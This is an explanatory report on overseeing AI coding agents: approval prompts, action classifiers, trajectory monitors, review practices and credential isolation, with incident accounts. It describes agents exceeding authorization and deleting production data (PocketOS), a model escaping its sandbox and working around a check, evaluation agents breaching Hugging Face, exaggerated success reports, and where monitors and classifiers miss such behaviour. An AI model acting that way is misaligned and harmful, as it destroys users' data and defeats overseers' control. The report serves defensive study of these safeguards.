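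Independent evidence on approval fatigue in coding agents is thinner. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or losing files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, so at least 6 reports involved both. The paper attributes the automatic approvals to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. Reports of failures can't show how often careful approval prevented one. Like Anthropic's data, they indicate that fatigue leads people to turn the prompts off as well as click through them.

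Older research on security warnings, most of it from outside software development, suggests the same thing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, cites findings that people pay less attention to a warning each time it returns, and that displaying a permission request doesn't mean the user understands it. The same paper cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have replaced approval with monitoring, so a session without prompts may still have human oversight.

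### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

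These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten sessions with serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, or how many sessions they were drawn from.

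Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional in those months. Those who turned it on may have done different work, or kept it away from live systems because Anthropic had advised them to. The result fits the tester study, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

### The launch tests and what their rates imply

In the launch tests, Anthropic estimated the classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate from 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It estimated the 17% miss rate from 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". The classifier missed only 5.7% of a larger set of artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

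A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate may be higher, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, and a classifier usually does better on the cases used to tune it.

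To see what the launch rates would mean in practice, suppose the classifier judges *N* = 10,000 actions, of which *D* = 10 are dangerous. The 10 is only for illustration, because nobody has measured the true share. Let *m* be the classifier's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate.

dangerous actions blocked = *D*(1 − *m*) = 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

false alarms = (*N* − *D*)*f* = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

If the misses are independent of each other, then

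chance that at least one dangerous action passes = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*D* = 1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%

A classifier that catches five out of six dangerous actions will still probably miss at least one over a long enough period, and one may be enough to lose a database. If the miss rate is at the low or high end of the confidence interval instead of 17%, the chance of missing at least one is about 61% or 97%, respectively.

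Misses are unlikely to be fully independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user might have said "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the project's history. If an agent repeats a similar action under the same vague instruction, the classifier will probably make the same mistake each time. In the extreme case, where one misreading decided all ten actions, the chance that any would pass would be only 17%, but if one passed, all ten would. The expected number that pass is 1.7 whether or not the misses are independent.

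The false alarms are less of a burden than 40 prompts would be, because the agent usually just has to try again, without interrupting the user. But about five in six entries in the log of blocked actions would be harmless, and someone who reviewed them all could easily become as inattentive as the testers.

### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich published a much worse result a month after the launch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The requests covered four kinds of task: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting unhealthy services and removing stale stored files. Within each kind, the wording ranged from an explicit command to a hint that some items "could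 use attention", and the scope ranged from a single named target to a broad group. Half of the requests involved a low-impact environment and half a high-impact one.

For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which items the user had authorized the agent to change. The forbidden items, such as a colleague's job with a similar name, closely resembled the authorized ones. The agents attempted 253 actions that would change something. A model classified each action by whether it touched only authorized items, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 44 of the 50 actions that both checked.

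| Actions | Dangerous actions that auto mode allowed | Harmless actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project, which skip the classifier (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Actions that the classifier judged (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from what the researchers counted. More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. In the test, those folders held records of jobs, services and stored files, so an edit could have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have judged. Forty-nine of the 51 dangerous edits occurred in one family, the removal of stored files. In an ordinary project, most edits change source code, which version control can restore. The test is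 closer to the situation of a team that keeps its live systems' settings in its repository.

The miss rate is still 70.3% when file edits are left out, so most of the gap must have another cause. The agents deleted branches only through commands that the classifier judged, and it allowed 17 of the 22 dangerous deletions. It also allowed 17 of 32 dangerous job cancellations, two of them through file edits. Both kinds of task closely resemble Anthropic's examples of actions that auto mode should block.

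The most likely explanation is the choice of tasks. In these tasks, the danger depended on who owned an item or which environment it belonged to, and the classifier doesn't receive the lists and search results that would show this. From the command alone, deleting a colleague's branch looks much like deleting one's own. Consistent with this explanation, auto mode missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the broadest group, which suggests that the classifier reacted more to the size of an operation than to who owned the targets. The researchers caution that the mix of tasks accounts for part of that trend.

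The miss rate varied only modestly with the vagueness of the request. It was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady rise between them. However the request was worded, the task environment was full of near matches.

Auto mode blocked a larger share of both permitted and unpermitted actions when the stakes were higher. Between the low-impact and high-impact environments, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. In the service-restart family, it blocked 13 of 40 permitted actions. That figure is inflated because agents often retried a blocked restart and each attempt counted separately.

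Over whole tasks, the benefit was small. The agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues state that their rates shouldn't be extended to everyday use, and that Anthropic's figure isn't necessarily wrong. More than half of the actions in their test were dangerous, a much higher share than a real team would normally see. The two sets of numbers mainly show that an action classifier's miss rate depends on the work, so a team whose agents handle shared resources with similar names should expect a miss rate above 17%.

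*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the classifier lacks context about the environment. The agent itself is unlikely to hold back from such actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 kinds of operational task with approval turned off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

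The independent test covered auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default and revised its rules. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after one round of changes. It isn't known how the current version would do on the 128 requests. Edits inside the working folder still skipped the classifier in a later version of Claude Code, which was used in *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026), a study of a competing approval system.

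### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI built a similar system for Codex but placed it at the sandbox boundary. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and in manual mode it must ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox's limits. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation stresses that the limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, or 240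 times as often.

In this example, 93% of the actions run inside the sandbox without anyone having to judge them, and a mistake there can damage only what the sandbox exposes. Because the reviewer doesn't check these actions, an agent could replace a payment library inside the project folder without triggering a review, just as in Claude Code.

OpenAI reports that the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, a miss rate of 9.7%. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real cases and each company wrote or collected its own tests. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that real users had approved. OpenAI uses this figure to show that Auto-review rarely gets in the way, but the figure treats the users' approvals as correct. Trębacz and colleagues say they built the system partly because users may approve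 requests when they are tired or lack expertise, so some of the reviewer's denials in the other 0.9% may have been right.

Trębacz and colleagues also found the same habits as Anthropic. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", and some users switched to full access because the approval prompts annoyed them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review guarantees nothing, since testers misled it, and that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

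### Review by hand where it matters

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. In its March post, it also says that moving to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, unless careful reviewers are very different from the testers. They may well be, since someone who runs the live database knows what its tables are for and will have to repair them if they are damaged. None of these studies measured such people working on their own systems, so the advice is based more on judgement than on data.

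The tester study suggests that asking less often won't be enough. Even early in a session, before fatigue could have built up much, people blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The prompt probably has to change too. For a production change, it should show the database, the table, the number of records affected and whether a backup exists, because a raw command leaves these out. The harness or the database should supply these details where possible, because the agent's description may be wrong. This recommendation is an inference from the incident reports and from how readily people reject plans. It would be easy to test by showing reviewers the same dangerous commands with and without the added details.

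Claude Code can combine review by a person with review by a classifier. An "ask" rule forces a prompt for the actions it matches, even in auto mode. The shop's owner could leave ordinary commands to the classifier and require a prompt for any command that touches the live database. The owner would then see perhaps two prompts in a session instead of 60, and each would be worth reading. If the rule failed to match such a command, the classifier would still judge it, subject to the miss rates above.

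Auto mode can also make departures more likely. After a block, the harness tells the agent to find another way. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt relies on them. This suits a user who wants the job finished overnight, but it works against the instruction in a deviation report to stop and ask before breaking a prohibition. The user therefore needs to put that instruction in the prompt explicitly.

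If the classifier blocks the new column in the orders table, for example, the agent may store the payment status somewhere else. The harness already records the block and the reason, so it could add both to the deviation report automatically and require the agent to state what it did instead.

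## Monitoring of agent activity and code changes in deployment

Both approval systems described above allow edits inside the project folder without review. Monitoring can cover those edits and any risky commands that a person or a classifier allowed by mistake. A trajectory monitor, usually a second model, reads what the agent did during the session. A diff check compares the changed files with the scope of the task.

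### What each record reveals

The simplest diff check is a path limit. Let *C* be the set of files that changed and *A* the set that the task allows the agent to change. The check flags the work whenever

*C* \ *A* ≠ ∅

that is, whenever at least one changed file lies outside the allowed set. The check is cheap and exact, but it ignores what is in the files. In the payment example, the replacement library sits in the checkout folder, where the owner expected new code, so it passes.

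| Event in the payment example | Trajectory monitor | Diff check |
|---|---|---|
| The named library fails to install | Has the command and its error message | Shows at most that the library is absent |
| The agent writes a replacement in the checkout folder | Can connect it with the failed installation | Passes a path limit, but fails a check that the code uses the named library |
| The agent adds the column through a file in the project | Has the edit | Flags the file if schema files are off limits |
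| The agent adds the column with a direct database command | Has the command | Misses it |
| The agent reports "Done" | Can compare the report with the instruction | Misses it |
| The code charges in pence instead of pounds | Probably misses it | Misses it unless a reviewer checks the calculation |

The trajectory monitor does better on most rows, but only if it has the owner's instruction and is told to check for departures from it. A monitor that looks for security breaches would probably treat 340 lines of home-made payment code as ordinary programming. The trajectory monitor also relies on a model's judgement, which can vary between readings, whereas a path limit gives the same result every time.

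### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor is a model that reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, and grades suspicious behaviour by severity. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes. Over five months, it processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

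With ten million trajectories, 1,000 alerts would be a rate of one in 10,000, and with more trajectories the rate would be lower. But this is the alert rate, and the rate of actual misbehaviour depends on how much the monitor missed. OpenAI compared the alerts with problems that employees had reported and found that the two agreed. That is reassuring about the kind of problem employees report, but it doesn't show what share of misbehaviour the monitor missed.

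Employee reports can be used to estimate a monitor's miss rate only if the reported cases are typical of all cases, and employees are more likely to report conspicuous ones. Suppose 100 sessions contain a serious departure, 20 of those are conspicuous, and employees report 10 of the conspicuous ones. If the monitor catches all 20 conspicuous departures and 8 of the other 80, it catches every departure that employees reported but misses 72% of the total.

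Reviewers could better estimate how many departures the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the sessions it passed. This takes a lot of reading when departures are rare. If reviewers read *n* sessions and find no departures, the 95% upper limit on the share with a departure is roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand clean sessions would put the limit at 0.1%, which still allows up to 10,000 missed cases among ten million trajectories. Planting known departures in test sessions takes less reading, but shows only whether the monitor catches the kinds of departure that someone thought to plant.

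### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public pull request. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after about an hour it got past its sandbox and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several contestants had already copied the technique into their own entries.

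In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked it. It said so at the time, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, which makes this a disclosed departure under the definitions used here. The case shows that disclosure during a long session helps only if someone reads it in time.

OpenAI concluded that checks on single actions were inadequate, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can produce a result the user would not approve. It paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions as the model works. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. The company also trained the model to remember instructions over long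 sessions, which it had been doing poorly. This weakness fits McMillan's finding that compliance with a written rule tends to fade during a session.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so fewer bad outcomes could partly reflect chance.

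The severity grades are open to argument too. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but did no harm because it timed out. Such a command is minor if graded by its outcome, but may not be if graded by what it could have done. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier, but that also depends on what the monitor catches.

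### From an alert to a response

The 99.9% coverage figure applied to internal coding. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research work such as evaluations. Readers therefore need to know what a coverage figure excludes in order to interpret it.

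OpenAI also had warnings that it did not act on. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. That article and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both report that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The evaluation continued, and the agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

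The August report therefore describes changes to both monitoring coverage and the response to alerts. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Making a pause the default is probably the most useful of these changes, because the June alert failed for lack of a decision.

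OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because the company was judging its own system after learning what to look for. Even a timely page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models face the same gap between alert and response. OpenAI's guide for them, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the monitor can block a request, but that setting up automatic alerts does not by itself stop a run. The developer's own program has to stop sending actions, keep the records, and avoid retrying the blocked work automatically. A block can also arrive after the program has received part of the model's output, so a program that acts on output as it arrives may already have done some of the damage.

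### Fewer flags from a model that is harder to read

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use, both inside the company and for customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also estimates how often the model misbehaves in coding work. The researchers took 54,218 past tasks from staff use of Codex, cut each conversation off before its last turn, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and the monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4.

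| Monitor's grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one example, a user asked for an emergency release of unreviewed code, and Astra bypassed a safeguard that should have prevented it. Severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, so the absence of severity 4 flags is weak evidence about ordinary deviations.

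Undisclosed substitutions are more likely to be in the first row. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical low-severity behaviour. Astra's 13.62% is about 7,400 tasks, or more than 200 for every severity 3 flag. A company that responds only to severe alerts would leave nearly all of these tasks for the user to deal with. However, a model assigned the flags, and the system card does not report how many were correct.

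The fall from 73 severe flags to 34 suggests that Astra behaves better, but the same document gives a reason for doubt. The monitor relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less informative. Let *b* be the share of tasks with serious misbehaviour and *m* the monitor's miss rate. Leaving false alarms aside, the expected number of flags among *N* tasks is

*N* × *b* × (1 − *m*)

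Either a lower *b* or a higher *m* would reduce the count. If the miss rate was 20% for Sol, it would have to be about 63% for Astra to explain the whole drop, which seems a large increase. Sol also misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra in a separate test of coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports. Better behaviour probably accounts for much of the difference, but the flag counts can't show how much.

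Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, doing so in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When the researchers excluded tasks where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. An outside critique, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that the largest improvements came in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident and that the gains were much smaller in more realistic settings.

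The evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes partly from tests in which nobody asked it to hide anything. A monitoring model answered questions about what Astra had done, using only its reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI scored the answers with a measure called g-mean², the product of the share of true cases caught and the share of innocent cases cleared:

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

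A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing. With Astra, the score fell when the monitor had only the reasoning and generally fell when it had the full record. The score rose when the monitor had only the actions and outputs, though OpenAI attributes some of that rise to quirks of the tests.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Wording also mattered. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code organization. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. In the payment example, the reasoning might mention "a small payments module" but not the library the owner named. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could miss the substitution, but the failed installation and the new file would still be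 in the record of actions.

### Delay, cost and privacy

A monitor that can interrupt the agent has to read the growing record as the session goes on, which costs much more than a single reading at the end. If a session has *k* steps of equal length and the monitor rereads everything each time, it reads

1 + 2 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2

steps in total. For a session of 100 steps that is 5,050, about 50 times as much as a single reading at the end. Storing earlier results or checking only after risky steps would reduce this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use of Astra came "with significant compute cost", but gives no amount. A small team might reasonably monitor continuously only when an agent can reach something it can't restore, and read other sessions afterwards.

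A trajectory may also contain customer records, passwords that appeared in an output, and whatever the developer typed. Sending it to a monitor creates another copy that the team must protect, and employees may not expect a colleague to read their sessions. The team can remove known secrets first and limit who may open a flagged session, though heavy redaction can remove the evidence behind the flag. Path limits avoid most of these problems because checking them requires only a list of changed files.

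Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's figures, or those of most other operators, because the underlying data is private. OpenAI has good reasons to keep staff sessions private, but it could let an outside group grade a random sample and publish the miss and false-alarm rates.

### Scope checks and automated review

Diff checks are easier for a team to run and test for itself. The team should keep the settings, such as the list of allowed paths, where the agent can't edit them.

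Protected tests prevent the agent from changing the standard the team uses to judge its work. The team can reject any edit to existing tests, or run the original copies against the new code. Neither method would find a problem in the payment example, because the agent's code passes the original tests without tampering. An agent sometimes has a good reason to change a test, so a person should review any edit that the rule rejects.

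A required reviewer is someone who must approve changes to certain files before the hosting service will merge them. The shop could require its database specialist to approve any schema change and its payments lead to approve any change in the checkout folder. The payments lead could then catch the replacement library, but only if they know which library the owner named. The pull request should therefore show the original instruction, since the agent's description of the change may omit it.

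In automated review, a model reads the diff and comments on it. It can review every change, but it may also introduce deviations of its own. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents five pull requests that were already correct and asked them to review and fix the code. Without an external checker, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made them in 20 runs and removed the feature altogether in the other five. When an external checker reported that there was nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a reviewing model should only comment on code unless a check has found a specific fault for it to fix.

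A reviewer that only comments on code can still lead an agent to go beyond its task. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add one option to astropy, a Python library for astronomy. An agent working without review wrote a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. In the reviewed version, a reviewing model asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. A second model, assigned to criticize the review, did not object that this was outside the task. The agent then added the function, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests. Automated reviewers should therefore be instructed to check whether each change belongs to the task.

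### Review at a company that doubled its output

Human review has to keep up with the volume of code that agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

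| Measure | Before | April 2026, or end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median length of a pull request also rose from 35 to 61 lines. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This trend suggests that reviewers gave each change less attention, although some may have read a change carefully and approved it without comment.

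Despite this, the usual quality measures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverse earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss defects and maintenance problems that take longer to appear.

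The measures reveal even less about undisclosed substitution. A merge means that the change passed whatever review the company applied, and that review had become lighter. A reversal happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the work instead of repairing it. If *s* is the share of pull requests with an undisclosed substitution, *d* the chance that someone notices and *r* the chance that they then reverse it, the share of work reversed for this reason is

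*s* × *d* × *r*

Suppose a team merges 1,000 pull requests, and 2% contain a substitution. If people notice half of the substitutions and reverse half of those they notice, then 10 of the 20 substitutions go unnoticed and 5 are reversed, a reversal rate of 0.5% of pull requests. Suppose the team then merges 2,000 with the same share of substitutions, but busier reviewers notice only a quarter and still reverse half of those. Now 30 of the 40 substitutions go unnoticed, and 5 are again reversed. The reversal rate has halved to 0.25%, while unnoticed substitutions have tripled. The company's data don't show that this happened there, but its flat rates would be compatible with it.

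The shop's replacement library would also not show up as a problem in these figures. It would count as one merged pull request, with no reversal or fix within two weeks, until a refund failed or someone found a security flaw. The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories. Its data are private, although it took no part in the analysis.

### How often reviewers notice changes outside the task

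No 2026 study appears to have directly measured how often reviewers catch changes outside the task. The closest is *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. One of these comments simply told the agent to use a function that the project already had. A comment like that could expose the home-made payment library. But the 6.5% is a share of comments and doesn't include problems that reviewers overlooked. Most of those comments also concern code that the agent left alone, not code it changed without permission.

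Other studies measure whether anyone reviewed the work, which sets an upper limit on what human reviewers could have caught before the merge. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the median project almost nothing merges without review. This paper calculates a rate for each project first, so a few busy projects that skip review cannot dominate the result. That difference in method may explain much of the disagreement.

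That study's breakdown by type of change is more worrying. In projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Projects seem to treat changes to tests as low risk, but a weakened test can hide a substitution from every later check. This is a good reason to require a reviewer for changes to existing tests.

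Code review is also less common where people run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among operators of agent fleets, however, the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

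*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though agents' work merged faster. Those comments might concern style, faults or scope, so their number doesn't show whether reviewers catch out-of-scope changes. A team can measure its own catch rate by slipping a few harmless out-of-scope changes into pull requests, blocking their release, and counting how many its reviewers and automated checks report. Some of these should change only the method, as the home-made payment library did, because a limit on which file paths the agent can change would catch the rest.

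## Incidents in which agents held production credentials

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. It could do this because it had found a production credential. Monitoring is little help against a loss this fast. OpenAI's monitor, for example, reviewed its staff's coding sessions within 30 minutes. Keeping production credentials away from the agent takes effect before the session starts, so it doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem in time.

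### How agents come to hold live credentials

Agents often get access to the production system without anyone deciding to grant it. The harness runs commands under the developer's account, so the agent gets whatever access the developer's machine already has.

Developers often keep a database address and password in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each program the user starts. Every command the agent runs inherits it. Configuration files hold the same kind of secret, usually in or near the project folder, where the agent can read them. When a developer logs in to a hosting service's command-line tool, the tool saves a token, and any program running as that user can then use the tool. The token may never appear in the text the model reads, so removing secrets from prompts and outputs doesn't remove the access.

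Some users deliberately grant production access so the agent can release code or repair a database. In other cases, a setting labelled "test" contains the production address and nobody has noticed.

An agent that comes across a credential may well use it, as OpenCode did in Dhuri's experiment.

### Keeping the live system out of reach

Security engineers call the general principle least privilege. Let *G* be the set of actions that a credential grants and *W* the set that the work needs. The excess is

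*G* \ *W*

which contains every action that the agent could take by mistake and has no reason to take. The measures below either shrink this set or shorten the time for which it exists.

The most basic measure is to give the test system its own database and account, and to give the agent only that account's password. In the payment example, the agent would also use the payment provider's test keys, which move no money. The two systems need separate permissions as well as separate names, because an agent with a token that works in both can still reach production.

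Tokens can also give narrower access. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the options at Railway, the hosting company that PocketOS used. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as the test system. Outside applications can instead ask the user for specific permissions. Railway's newer connection for agents has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects to expose. It issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk. Expiry matters because an agent that finds a token left in a file can use it only until it expires.

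Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or changing data. Supabase, a database hosting company, recommends in its documentation that agents have read-only access to a single project by default (Willison, 2025). Willison, a software developer, still sees an enormous risk in connecting an agent to a database this way. The agent can read private records, and hostile text stored among them may contain instructions to send those records elsewhere.

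A broker keeps the credential in a separate program that the agent can't inspect. When the agent asks to change a web address, for example, the broker checks the request, then forwards it with the credential attached. The check matters as much as the secrecy, because a broker that forwarded every request would protect the credential but still let the agent delete the database.

Network limits prevent the agent's commands from reaching the live system, so a password the agent finds is useless from inside the sandbox. These limits work well when the test and live databases have different addresses. If a hosting service manages both through one address, as Railway does, blocking that address also stops legitimate work on the test system.

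All of these measures depend on correct configuration. In July 2026, Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, reported that a test environment meant to be offline had been connected to the internet by mistake. A model treated a real website as part of the exercise and attacked it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The main first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes before release.

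The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent used the token to delete the production volume with a single request, and Railway's API required no confirmation.

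Crane's post says that this happened "yesterday afternoon" and that the post was written on a Saturday, which puts the deletion on Friday, 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, give the same date.

On Saturday, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which Crane believed was the newest usable one. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, which was harder because the backups were stored with the live data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab, who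 works for Railway, says the customer got everything back. The data was therefore not permanently lost, contrary to a widely repeated claim, but the customers went through days of disruption.

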